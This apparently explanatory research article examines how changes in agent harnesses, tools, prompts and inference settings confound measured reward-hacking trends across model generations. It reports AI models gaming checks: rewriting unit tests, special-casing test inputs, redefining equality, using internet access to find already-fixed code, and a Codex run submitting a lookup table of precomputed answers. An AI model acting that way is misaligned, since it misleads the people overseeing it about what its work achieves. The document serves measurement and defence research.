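# Changes in harness, tools and inference settings as a confound in reward hacking trends across model generations

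## What does a reward hacking trend compare, and what surrounds the model in each test?

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Researchers also call it specification gaming or, when a model does it on a test, cheating. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, traces it to the use of proxies. Developers who want helpful conversation measure user ratings, and developers who want working code count the unit tests it passes (short programs that check whether other code gives the right answer). A model can score well on these proxies without doing what the developers wanted.

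The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high numerical reward. A model earns no reward while it is being tested. According to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a 2025 report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, cheating in a test is evidence of what the model learned in training.

Several groups have given the same tasks to successive models to see whether newer ones reward hack more or less often. In each test, software around the model supplies instructions, opens files, runs programs and ends the attempt. Developers keep changing this software as well as the models, so a difference in hacking rates between two generations may come from the models, the software, or both.

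### A coding agent and an editable test file

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files and run commands. Suppose one is given a small project in which the function `is_prime` should report whether a number is prime. Some of the project's tests fail, and the agent must make them pass. The designer wants it to fix the function, but the agent can also read and edit the test file, so it could instead change the expected answers to match what the broken function returns.

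That edit is an exploit, meaning one particular unintended route to a high score, and the same project allows others. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents this kind of access and sorted their exploits into four types. Some models rewrote the tests, and some wrote special code for the exact inputs in the tests. Others redefined the equality check so that every comparison came out true, or had the function count its own calls so that it could give two different answers to the same input.

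Whether such a trick counts as cheating could depend on what the model understood, which is hard to establish. NIST, the US standards institute, avoids this problem in its 2025 account of cheating on evaluations. It says that what matters for measurement is whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, not whether the model broke a written rule or should have known better. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalize models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions.

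The hack rate is the share of runs in which a model uses an exploit, where a run is one attempt at one task. The figure means little unless the tester states which runs count. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests so that they contradicted the written specification, and defined the "cheating rate" as the share of these impossible tasks that a model passes, so an agent that tries an exploit and still fails isn't counted as cheating. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, reported both attempts and successes when it searched its old test records. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, it found eight edits to test code by OpenAI's o4-mini and a few by other models. None of them raised a score, because the scoring system restores the test files before grading. o4-mini's hack rate for that exploit is therefore above zero if attempts count, but zero if only successes count.

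### One run from start to finish

Nearly everything in a run passes through the harness, or scaffold, which is the software around the model. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the harness builds the context (the text the model receives at each step), carries out tool calls, checks outputs, and determines when to retry and when to stop. The setup is everything in a test run except the model and the tasks: the harness, tools, sandbox, inference settings and prompts. One run of the `is_prime` agent illustrates where a test made in 2026 could differ from one made in 2025.

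The run opens with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the task and often comes from the harness or the model's provider. It can range from a line or two to several pages. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares four harnesses. The two commercial ones, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, give the model much more elaborate instructions than METR's own two, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks. An evaluator who switched from one kind of harness to the other between the two years would have changed the model's instructions without changing the task.

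The task text comes next, and here it tells the model to repair `is_prime` so that the tests pass. This text may change between model generations, though anyone building a trend treats it as fixed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to its measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete, removed 15 tasks and rewrote the definitions of 40, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had an error, or the task was easy to reward-hack. Those are good reasons, but removing the easily hacked tasks would by itself lower the hack rate of every later model.

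The model now reasons, writing text to itself before it acts. How much it writes depends partly on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before and between its actions. Reasoning effort is one of the inference settings, which describe how the model is run. The others are limits on time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), sampling settings, and any routing or filtering by the provider. In 2025 Zhong and colleagues gave their reasoning models either medium effort or a budget of 4,096 thinking tokens. That budget can't be reused with the newest Claude models. According to *Adaptive thinking*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and the Fable 5 models return an error when a request sets a fixed thinking budget.

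Named effort levels do not solve this, because the same name can mean different things on different models. For example, the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. The default level can also change. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists medium as the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and high as the default for earlier Opus models, so a tester who never sets the level runs the newer model one level lower.

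A model cannot open a file itself, so to read the tests it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool, a command such as `view` and a path such as `test_primes.py`. The editing tool for Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a command to undo the last edit, and the one for Claude 4 models does not. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* tells developers to always use the version that matches the model, and following that advice changes the tool each time the model changes. The form of a tool call can change too. SWE-bench runs all models through one deliberately simple harness, but release 1.x of that harness picked commands out of the model's ordinary text, while release 2.x uses structured tool calls. Release 1.x also set the temperature, which governs randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero wherever a model allowed it, and 2.x leaves it unset. The maintainers warn that results from the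 two releases are "not necessarily comparable".

The harness carries out the request in a sandbox, the isolated computer in which the agent works, with its own files, permissions and network access. These settings alone can determine whether an exploit works. An agent can edit a writable test file, but the same attempt returns an error if a 2026 tester has made the file read-only. When CAISI gave agents internet access during SWE-bench Verified so that they could install software packages, OpenAI's o3 twice used it to look up a newer version of the code in which the bug was already fixed. An exploit's availability is whether it can be found and carried out in a given setup. Cutting the internet connection makes o3's exploit unavailable, but an agent can still edit a writable test file.

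The harness then returns all or part of the result to the model as text. Since July 2025, Anthropic's editing tool has accepted an optional limit on how many characters of a file to show. If the limit is low, the model won't see the expected answers near the end of a long test file, and so can hardly copy them, unless it requests those lines.

The model repeats a cycle of reasoning, tool call and result, and harnesses arrange that cycle differently. In ReAct, the simplest of the four harnesses METR compared, the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses its next action. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and a further group rates the proposals. Only the top-rated action goes to the sandbox. An agent inclined to edit the test file could do so directly under ReAct, but under Triframe the edit would run only if it were rated above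 the other proposals.

A stopping rule ends the run when the model submits its work or runs out of steps, tokens or time. The rule affects the hack rate because exploits take time to find. In one *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) experiment, models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games and a hidden solution they could exploit. They often needed several games to discover it, and once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again. A test that stopped after one game would have recorded many of those runs as clean. More time may not always increase hacking, however. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents ten minutes in *EvilGenie* and thought a longer limit might produce more hacking, or might let agents replace an early hack with a correct answer.

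After the agent finishes, a script runs the tests and records a pass or a fail. If the script uses the agent's copy of the test file, the edited answers pass, and if it restores the original, they fail. Neither result establishes whether the agent hacked, so testers need another way to tell. Zhong and colleagues used impossible tasks, which an agent can pass only by hacking. Most testers have a language model judge the record of each run and then check by hand the runs it flags, as METR and CAISI did. A tester who upgrades the judge model between 2025 and 2026 may find more hacks in the same behaviour.

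Drift is any change in the setup between testing one model and testing the next, whether or not anyone noticed it. It includes deliberate changes, such as making the test file read-only, and changes that come with the new model, such as its lower default effort, which a tester could easily miss.

### How the runs become a trend

To measure a reward hacking trend, a researcher runs successive models on a fixed set of tasks, calculates each model's hack rate, and plots the rates against release date or some measure of ability. CAISI lists tracking trends as one use of evaluations in general, along with informing decisions about real-world use.

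If more capable models game their tests more, benchmark scores increasingly overstate what the models can do, and developers will find it harder to check the work of the systems they most need to check. If more capable models game their tests less, training against the habit may be working. Rogero surveyed the field in September 2026 and called the results mixed. The software company Cursor found more hacking among more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues also found more hacking among more capable models, but their exception was Claude models. On a third benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models hacked less overall. These groups used different tasks and setups, so the disagreement alone does not show that any of them is wrong.

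A confound is something that changes along with the thing under study and can produce the same effect by itself. Suppose a model edits the `is_prime` test file in 20 of 100 runs in 2025, and its successor does so in 8 of 100 in 2026, after the tester has made the file read-only in half of the 2026 runs. If only successful edits count, the older model would probably have edited the file in about 10 runs under the new conditions, so the file permissions would account for most of the apparent improvement.

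A bridge run checks for this directly by having the same model attempt the same tasks under both the old setup and the new one. METR did this with five models when it moved its tests from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to a widely used system called Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. This is an interaction, meaning that the same change of setup affects different models by different amounts. METR was measuring task success rather than hacking, but hack rates could be affected in the same way.

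### Three questions a trend can answer

Someone who asks whether newer models hack more may be asking about the bare model in one setup, the bare model across many setups, or the product that people use. A change of harness means something different in each case.

If a trend is meant to compare the models alone, changing the harness between tests introduces error. A model cannot edit a file without a harness, so evaluators try to keep everything around the model the same, usually by running all the models in one harness. CAISI similarly recommends standardizing what agents may and may not do on each benchmark. Zhang and colleagues stress that the result holds only for the harness used. A shared harness also may not suit every model equally. In METR's preliminary measurements, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

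To learn how a model behaves across setups, the researcher has to vary the harness on purpose. Zhang and colleagues recommend a grid in which every model runs under every harness. The grid can separate the model's effect from the harness's effect and show how the two interact. It yields a spread of hack rates for each model, but costs several times as much as running every model under one harness.

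Most people use a model inside its native harness, the one its developer ships for it, so a test of the product also tests that harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and it reversed the decision on April 7. From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, and it removed the line four days later. All three changes affected Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but the API, the direct connection that developers use to reach the model, was unaffected.

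Anthropic was investigating complaints about quality and published no hack rates for those weeks. But if someone had measured how often Claude Code edited test files in February and again in late March, a difference would have been a true finding about the product but not about Opus 4.6.

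## How can a change in the test setup look like a change in the model?

R(M, S) is the hack rate of model M in setup S. The tasks and the rule for counting runs stay the same throughout. In 2025 an evaluator tests an old model, M₁, in setup S₁. In 2026 the evaluator tests a new model, M₂, in a changed setup, S₂. The slope of a line from R(M₁, S₁) to R(M₂, S₂) mixes the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the setup.

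### Splitting the difference

The rates in this example are invented. The evaluator has measured only two of the four, the 10% and the 20%.

| | Old setup (S₁) | New setup (S₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (M₁) | 10% | 25% |
| New model (M₂) | 8% | 20% |

The new model hacks less than the old one in both setups, by 2 points in the old setup and 5 points in the new one, but the hack rate doubles on the evaluator's chart.

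To split the 10-point rise, add and subtract one of the rates that the evaluator never measured. Using the new model in the old setup gives:

R(M₂, S₂) − R(M₁, S₁) = [R(M₂, S₁) − R(M₁, S₁)] + [R(M₂, S₂) − R(M₂, S₁)]

20 − 10 = (8 − 10) + (20 − 8) = −2 + 12

Here the model changes first and the setup second. Changing the setup first means using the old model in the new setup:

R(M₂, S₂) − R(M₁, S₁) = [R(M₁, S₂) − R(M₁, S₁)] + [R(M₂, S₂) − R(M₁, S₂)]

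20 − 10 = (25 − 10) + (20 − 25) = 15 − 5

Both splits are correct. The evaluator would have seen a change of −2 points by keeping the old setup, or −5 by using the new setup from the start. The setup effect is 15 points on the old model and 12 on the new one. The interaction is the difference between these two setup effects, 12 − 15 = −3, which equals the difference between the two model effects, −5 − (−2) = −3. The total rise of 10 points is therefore −2 for the model, +15 for the setup and −3 for the interaction.

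An evaluator who wants one figure for the model can average over setups. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses on medical tasks, defines a model's effect as its mean score across harnesses minus the overall mean. The new model in the example hacks 3.5 points less than the old one by that method, and the new setup adds 13.5 points. These figures depend on which setups are averaged. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar split to the variance of scores across many models and harnesses.

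### Why one correction does not fit every model

Suppose the evaluator notices the drift, reruns the old model in the new setup and finds the 15-point effect. Subtracting 15 points from the new model's 20% would overcorrect, giving 5% when its true rate in the old setup is 8%. Hacking would appear to have fallen by half, from 10% to 5%, when it really fell by a fifth. The 3-point error comes from an interaction between model and setup, because the new setup adds 15 points to the old model's rate but only 12 to the new model's. For a third model that hacked in 12% of runs in the new setup, the same correction would give an impossible rate of minus 3%.

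Dividing would have worked better here, because the new setup multiplies both models' rates by 2.5, and 20% divided by 2.5 is 8%. So whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses task success in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. On that scale the example has a small interaction, because the new setup multiplies the old model's odds of hacking by 3 and the new model's by 2.875. An evaluator who has never run the new model in the old setup cannot tell which scale is right.

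A change in setup doesn't reliably multiply real models' cheating rates by the same factor either. Zhong and colleagues ran two models on the same impossible software tasks under a strict prompt and a looser one. The looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. If we estimate Opus's strict-prompt rate from its 55% under the looser prompt, subtracting GPT-5's 12-point increase gives 43% and dividing by GPT-5's ratio gives 45%, both below the measured 50%.

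Sometimes the direction of the effect differs too. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and added a rule against using them to half of the prompts. The rule lowered GPT-5.4's hack rate by 24.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, but that estimate is also compatible with no change. If a setup change truly raises one model's rate and lowers another's, subtracting the same number from both rates, or dividing both by it, can't correct for the change.

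### The steps of a hack

For a hack to appear in a trend, the exploit must be open, and the model must need it because the honest route is hard or has failed. The model must then find the exploit, choose to use it and carry it out, and the evaluator must detect it. As a simplification, the hack rate is the product of the probabilities of these six conditions, each given the earlier ones.

Interactions are easy to produce because the factors multiply. Suppose the exploit in the invented example was open in 40% of runs in the old setup and in all runs in the new one, and nothing else changed. Each model's rate would rise by a factor of 2.5, from 10% to 25% for one and from 8% to 20% for the other. The same setup change would add 15 percentage points for the model that hacked more and 12 for the other.

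Different parts of the setup affect different steps. The table lists changes that would bias a trend if an evaluator made them between testing the old model and testing the new one. Changing the judge biases the trend in the same way, even though the judge acts after the run ends.

| Step | What acts on it | Makes the new model look worse | Makes the new model look better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit is open | Sandbox permissions, network access | Adding internet access | Making test files read-only |
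| Model needs it | Time and token limits, tools for honest work | Tighter limits | Better debugging tools |
| Model finds it | Context, search tools, number of steps | Listing every file at the start | Cutting tool output short |
| Model chooses it | System prompt, reasoning effort, a way to give up | Dropping a rule against editing tests | Letting the model report a faulty task |
| Model carries it out | Editing and command tools, step limit | A more reliable editing tool | A lower step limit |
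| Evaluator detects it | Logs, visible reasoning, the judge | A more sensitive judge | Hidden reasoning |

Closing exploits in the test environment can greatly reduce measured hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step office and programming tasks with natural shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers near the input data. Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, protecting the files used in scoring, checking intermediate steps and randomizing intermediate outputs. The average hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% against 82.8%). If an evaluator hardened the tests this way between two model generations, hacking would seem to nearly disappear even if the models were no different.

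To vary the need for an exploit, Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with the same exploits available. The harder versions had more data, tighter time and memory limits, and additional checks, and the median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models hacked more, by between 1.2 and 8.4 points, though the smallest increases were not individually significant. Since the data and checks also changed, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the tighter limits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* comes closer to isolating it in its Wordle games, where only the number of allowed guesses was reduced. Across that study's games, hack rates generally rose with difficulty.

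A more capable model also needs exploits less often, and a trend should show that real difference between models. But the same time limit can be tight for one model and generous for another, so changing it will affect them unequally.

A model may need only one command to find the exploit. In one of Thaman's tasks, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain records, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. It listed the directory, noticed the file of precomputed answers, and used two tool calls to get the answers and write them down. If the harness had included the directory listing in the opening prompt, o3 would not have needed to list the directory itself.

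It is harder to predict whether settings that affect the model's choice will raise or lower the hack rate. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) had models play a sales agent who could reach a quota only by logging invalid sales. With more reasoning, Claude models did this less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did it more often. The researchers also found that some open models, before training in reasoning, made too little progress on a data-entry task to reach the point where they could cheat. A harness that did more of the routine work might raise the hack rate of these weak models without changing that of strong ones.

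One change can also act on several steps at once. Zhong and colleagues compared giving an agent a single submission with giving it several and showing it which tests had failed after each attempt. On average across their models, the extra attempts raised the honest pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. Feedback helps a model finish honestly, which reduces the need to cheat, but on an impossible task the model can also learn from it that no honest solution will pass.

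A single run can also contain more than one exploit. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of weaknesses in agent tests, found reward hacking in 314 of 456 runs, and 80 of those 314 contained more than one independent episode. If a new sandbox blocks one exploit and the agent uses another, the share of runs with a hack may not fall.

Reported hack rates also depend on how cheating is detected. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, language-model monitors caught between 42% and 65% of the cheating on the software tasks. If the true hack rate stayed at 20% and a tester switched from the weakest of these monitors to the strongest, the reported rate would rise from 8.4% to 13%, ignoring false alarms. The reported rate also depends on the threshold for flagging a run. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faulty systems, a judge gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of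 at least 0.3 counts as an attempt, and a score of at least 0.85 counts as an exploit.

### Noise shrinks with more runs, drift does not

The same model in the same setup won't hack in exactly the same number of runs each time, but the size of this random noise is predictable. If p is the hack rate and n the number of independent runs, the standard error of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the invented example, with 100 runs per model, the standard error of the difference between 10% and 20% is 5 points, so the 95% interval for the rise runs from about 0 to 20 points. With 10,000 runs per model, the standard error is 0.5 points and the interval runs from about 9 to 11.

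The larger test gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. It converges on 10, the sum of the model effect and the setup effect, but the model effect alone is −2 or −5. The same setup change affects every run of the new model, so adding runs does not remove the error. An evaluator who looks only at the narrow interval will be more confident than before that hacking has doubled.

Adding tasks has a similar limit. Hardy and colleagues studied how reliably agent benchmarks rank models, where a reliability of 1 means that measured differences reflect only lasting differences between the models. As the number of tasks grows without end, reliability on a single benchmark approaches

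V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × harness)/k]

where V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, V(model × harness) is the variance due to their interaction with the harness, and k is the number of harnesses. The number of tasks has dropped out, and only more harnesses can shrink the remaining error. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, unlimited tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to just 0.153. These results concern task success, but the algebra applies equally to hack rates.

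That formula omits any harness effect that is the same for every model, because such an effect cancels when all models are tested on the same harnesses. It does not cancel in a trend where the old and new models were tested in different setups, so a setup change would distort the trend even if it affected every model equally.

More elaborate statistics cannot rescue a trend whose setup changed with every model release. Suppose an analyst fits the equation

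hack rate = a + b × (new model) + c × (new setup)

where each bracket is 1 if the run used the new version and 0 if it did not. In every run the evaluator has made, the two brackets hold the same value. The data therefore fix only the sum, b + c = 10. A model effect of 10 with no setup effect fits perfectly, and so does −2 with 12, or −5 with 15. A series of six models, each tested in its own setup, has the same ambiguity at every step. Controlling for release date doesn't help, because the date changes with the model too.

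Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem in one of the experiments in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. They let the models decide only whether to retry or skip after a fault, and no model skipped in 120 episodes. The researchers therefore could not tell what skipping would have done, and they call such an effect "non-identified, not merely low-powered". More runs would help a low-powered experiment, which has too few, but a non-identified effect needs a different experiment. One option is a bridge run, which would supply one of the missing rates in the invented example.

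Knowing exactly what changed in the setup can still rule out some explanations. Suppose the only change was to make the test files read-only, and that this cannot raise any model's hack rate. If the measured rate rises from 10% to 20%, the new model would have hacked in at least 20% of runs in the old setup, so the setup change cannot explain the rise. If the measured rate falls, the cause could still be the setup change, the new model or both, as in the `is_prime` example.

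## How much does the agent harness change the rate of reward hacking?

To measure the effect of a harness, an experimenter has to run the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses. Zhong and colleagues did this with eight models in October 2025. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now old, but the design is still instructive because the researchers also separately varied the prompt, the agent's access to the tests, the number of submissions and the option to give up.

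### Tasks that an agent can pass only by hacking

ImpossibleBench takes its tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in one of two ways. For "one-off" tasks, it changed a single expected answer, so a test requiring f(2) to equal 4 might now require 5. For "conflicting" tasks, it kept the original test and added a copy with a different answer, so f(2) had to equal both 4 and 5. The researchers told agents to prioritize the written specification over the tests, and an agent that does so fails both kinds of task.

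A faulty edit could leave a task that an honest agent can still pass. The researchers checked the SWE-bench tasks for this by running the altered tests on the original programmers' fix and on the unrepaired code, and dropped any task where either one passed. That removed 8.8% of the one-off edits and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, and 349 tasks remained in each version. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so the researchers did not check its 103 tasks this way.

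No model can pass these tasks honestly in any harness, but the harness can still affect whether a model finds an exploit, chooses to use it and manages to carry it out. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. This difference could reflect the tasks as well as the harness, because the default was a full harness for SWE-bench and a minimal one for LiveCodeBench.

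### A minimal harness against a full one

On the SWE-bench tasks, the minimal harness ran one shell command from each reply. The full harness offered structured tools for running commands and Python code, editing files and writing down thoughts. Both allowed 50 turns. On LiveCodeBench, the minimal harness had no tools. The model received the function and its tests in the prompt and sent back code, for up to 10 turns. The full harness put the function and the tests in two files and allowed 25 turns with tools.

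Agents in the full harness solved more of the ordinary SWE-bench tasks and cheated on more of the impossible ones. The LiveCodeBench results are less clear. Most models cheated more in the full harness, some even though they solved fewer of the original puzzles, and o3 was the main exception. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models are more inclined to cheat in harnesses with tools because developers mostly train them in such harnesses, but they did not test this explanation.

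The prompts could also explain some of the difference. The full SWE-bench harness showed the agent the exact command that would run the tests for grading, and advised it to check the failing tests for the expected behaviour. The minimal harness instead advised the agent to write its own script to reproduce the bug, and asked for a general fix to non-test files. Both prompts prohibited editing the tests. On LiveCodeBench, the minimal harness also gave the agent no test file to edit. Because the experiment replaced the whole harness, its effect cannot be attributed to the tools alone.

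Skill at ordinary work may also help a model cheat. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, and suggested that even a cheating agent needs time to understand a complicated project. Thaman found more cheating when office and programming tasks were made harder, but those tasks had honest solutions, so the added difficulty also increased the need for an exploit. An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, whether the original task was easy or hard. A harness that helps an agent navigate a project could therefore increase cheating without making the model more willing to cheat.

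### What each part of the setup did

Changing the harness often changes the prompt too. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts, all of which prohibited changing the tests, on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests. The strictest dropped the request to pass and told the agent to look for flawed tests and to stop and explain if it found one. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. Scores on the original puzzles did not differ significantly between the four prompts, so checking only task success would not have revealed the change in cheating.

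Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Read-only tests restored the success rate on those tasks and stopped agents from cheating by editing the tests, though agents could still write special code for the test inputs or redefine the equality check. How much read-only tests helped depended on how each model usually cheated. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3 each used all four types of exploit in more than 14% of their cheating runs. Making the tests read-only was therefore particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1. If an evaluator had introduced that protection halfway through a trend, the Claude models would have seemed to improve more than the OpenAI models.

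Letting agents submit repeatedly with feedback raised the average cheating rate by only 5 percentage points, but giving them the option to stop made a much bigger difference. The default prompt told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but the default harness kept them working for a fixed number of turns. In another version, the agent could submit the text `flag_for_human_intervention`, and the harness would end the run immediately. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated on 50% of these tasks without the option, changed much less. An evaluator comparing GPT-5 with Opus 4.1 would therefore have found similar cheating rates in the default harness and a large difference in the version with the option to stop.

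### A harness swap with an honest route open

The harness may have a smaller effect on tasks that have an honest solution, as most tasks outside ImpossibleBench do. Prasad and colleagues gave agents data and asked them to build a model that predicts a target value. In one task, rows from the same source, such as one user or device, appear in both the training data and the public test data. An agent can score well on the public test by looking up that source's earlier values instead of learning to predict them, but it will then score poorly on hidden data from new sources.

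The researchers tested Claude models in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex and four other models in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Any difference between a Claude model and GPT-5.4 could therefore come from the harness. To check, they reran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode and paired each new run with a run in the model's native harness that used the same task, data size, prompt and random seed. A separate model, GLM-5.2, judged the runs.

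| | Native harness | OpenCode | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (112 pairs) | 50.9% | 58.0% | +7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (97 pairs) | 71.1% | 67.0% | −4.1 |
| Gap between the models | 20.2 points | 9.0 points | −11.2 |

Some combinations of task, data size and prompt had more pairs than others. When Prasad and colleagues weighted all 18 combinations equally, the change was +4.7 points for GPT-5.4 (95% interval −3.8 to +13.2) and −4.2 points for Sonnet 4.6 (−11.4 to +3.3). They report no significant effect of the harness.

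The paper also draws the stronger conclusion that "model differences are not explained by the execution harness", which the data cannot support. The gap between the two models fell by more than half when both ran in OpenCode. On the equally weighted figures, it shrank by 8.9 points. Combining the two intervals as if their errors were independent gives a range from about 2 points of widening to 20 points of shrinking, so the harness could have had no effect on the gap or could have produced nearly all of it.

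The same intervals imply standard errors of about 4.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.8 for Sonnet 4.6. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance, a true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 12 points for GPT-5.4 and between 10 and 11 for Sonnet 4.6. For the change in the gap, the threshold is about 16 points. The experiment would have missed a true effect of 8 points on GPT-5.4 more than half the time.

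The experiment makes very large effects unlikely. Prasad and colleagues put the probability that the effect is smaller than 15 points in either direction at 99.1% for GPT-5.4 and 99.8% for Sonnet 4.6. Even a 15-point effect would be much smaller than the 45-point drop that GPT-5 showed in ImpossibleBench when it could give up. One plausible reason is that changing the harness left both the shortcut and the main instructions in place. The shortcut in BAITBENCH is in the data, which an agent can read in any of these harnesses, and the main instructions are in a document in the agent's workspace.

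A technical fault may have lowered the measured hack rate of another model, Kimi K2.5. Its rate was 20.8%, the lowest of the seven models, but 99 of its 178 judged runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that recorded at least one, the rate was 46.8%. It is unclear from the surviving files whether Kimi made little effort or the provider returned empty or truncated responses. When the researchers asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, all 17 matched Kimi runs recorded experiments, and the hack rate rose from 29.4% to 70.6%. A new harness could produce a similar rise merely by increasing the number of runs that record experiments.

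### Search loops and self-review

Some harnesses run a coding agent many times and keep the best result. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the method of choosing that result affects reward hacking. Its 30 tasks ask an agent to build a whole program, such as a database or a C compiler. The agent can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests use the same features in combination. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

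Zhao and colleagues combined Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode with three search methods. Linear improves one program step by step. Autoresearch does the same but keeps a record of the version with the best visible score. AIDE explores several branches and builds on the most promising one. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points under all three methods. Codex had its largest gap under Autoresearch and its best hidden score under AIDE, but OpenCode had its largest gap under AIDE. No method consistently reduced hacking, and they conclude that the search method matters less than the capability of the model.

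A search method can turn a single hack into the final result. In one AIDE run, Codex wrote a genuine 7,900-line C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned precomputed answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it. Because the agent had produced both programs, a harness with a different selection rule could have submitted the compiler instead.

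Most of the gap in SpecBench came from programs whose features worked separately but failed together. Deliberate exploits were rare, so these gaps are not hack rates in the usual sense. A harness that helps an agent build better programs would reduce the gap even if the agent were just as likely to cheat. The design also doesn't allow a comparison of Codex and Claude Code as harnesses, because each ran only its own developer's model.

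An earlier study by the same group, reprinted with *SpecBench*, added a self-review step in which the model checked its work for reward hacking. A run counted as hacking if it improved the public score without improving performance in more realistic use. On tasks that involved speeding up GPU programs, the hack rate was 78.5% without self-review and 59.1% when a review followed each apparent improvement. On a set of scheduling and packing problems, the same step raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. Reviews after a random 15% of steps also reduced hacking on the GPU tasks, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not. The pattern has no obvious explanation, so part of it may be noise.

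### Harness effects on task success

Many more studies have measured how a harness affects task success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source harnesses, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three ways of organizing an agent's work. Zhang and colleagues built three harnesses of increasing sophistication and also cite results from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated agents on nine benchmarks. The table gives the largest difference that each study found for a single model.

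| Study | Tasks | Harnesses | Largest difference in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 50 command-line tasks | Goose, OpenCode, OpenHands-SDK | 8 points (MiniMax M2.5) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 SWE-bench tasks | Minimal, improved, full | 13 points (GLM-5.1) |
| Starace | General-assistant questions | ReAct, planner with actor and rater, planner then executor | 28 points (Claude Opus 4.7) |
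| Kapoor and colleagues | 50 SWE-bench tasks | A specialized coding harness, a generalist one | Nearly 48 points (o4-mini) |

These numbers vary partly because some studies compared more similar harnesses than others did. Vats and Golev chose three mature products and gave them nearly the same system prompt. The minimal harness of Zhang and colleagues could not retry a failed tool call or shorten a long history, so it left plenty of room for improvement. The generalist harness in Kapoor and colleagues' work had to work on several benchmarks, while the one it was compared with was made for repairing code.

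Some of the differences are also less certain than they look. Vats and Golev's 8-point difference comes from only 50 tasks, and its interval runs from 0 to 18 points. Starace's 28-point difference excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct agent in that study also had a different set of web tools from the other two agents.

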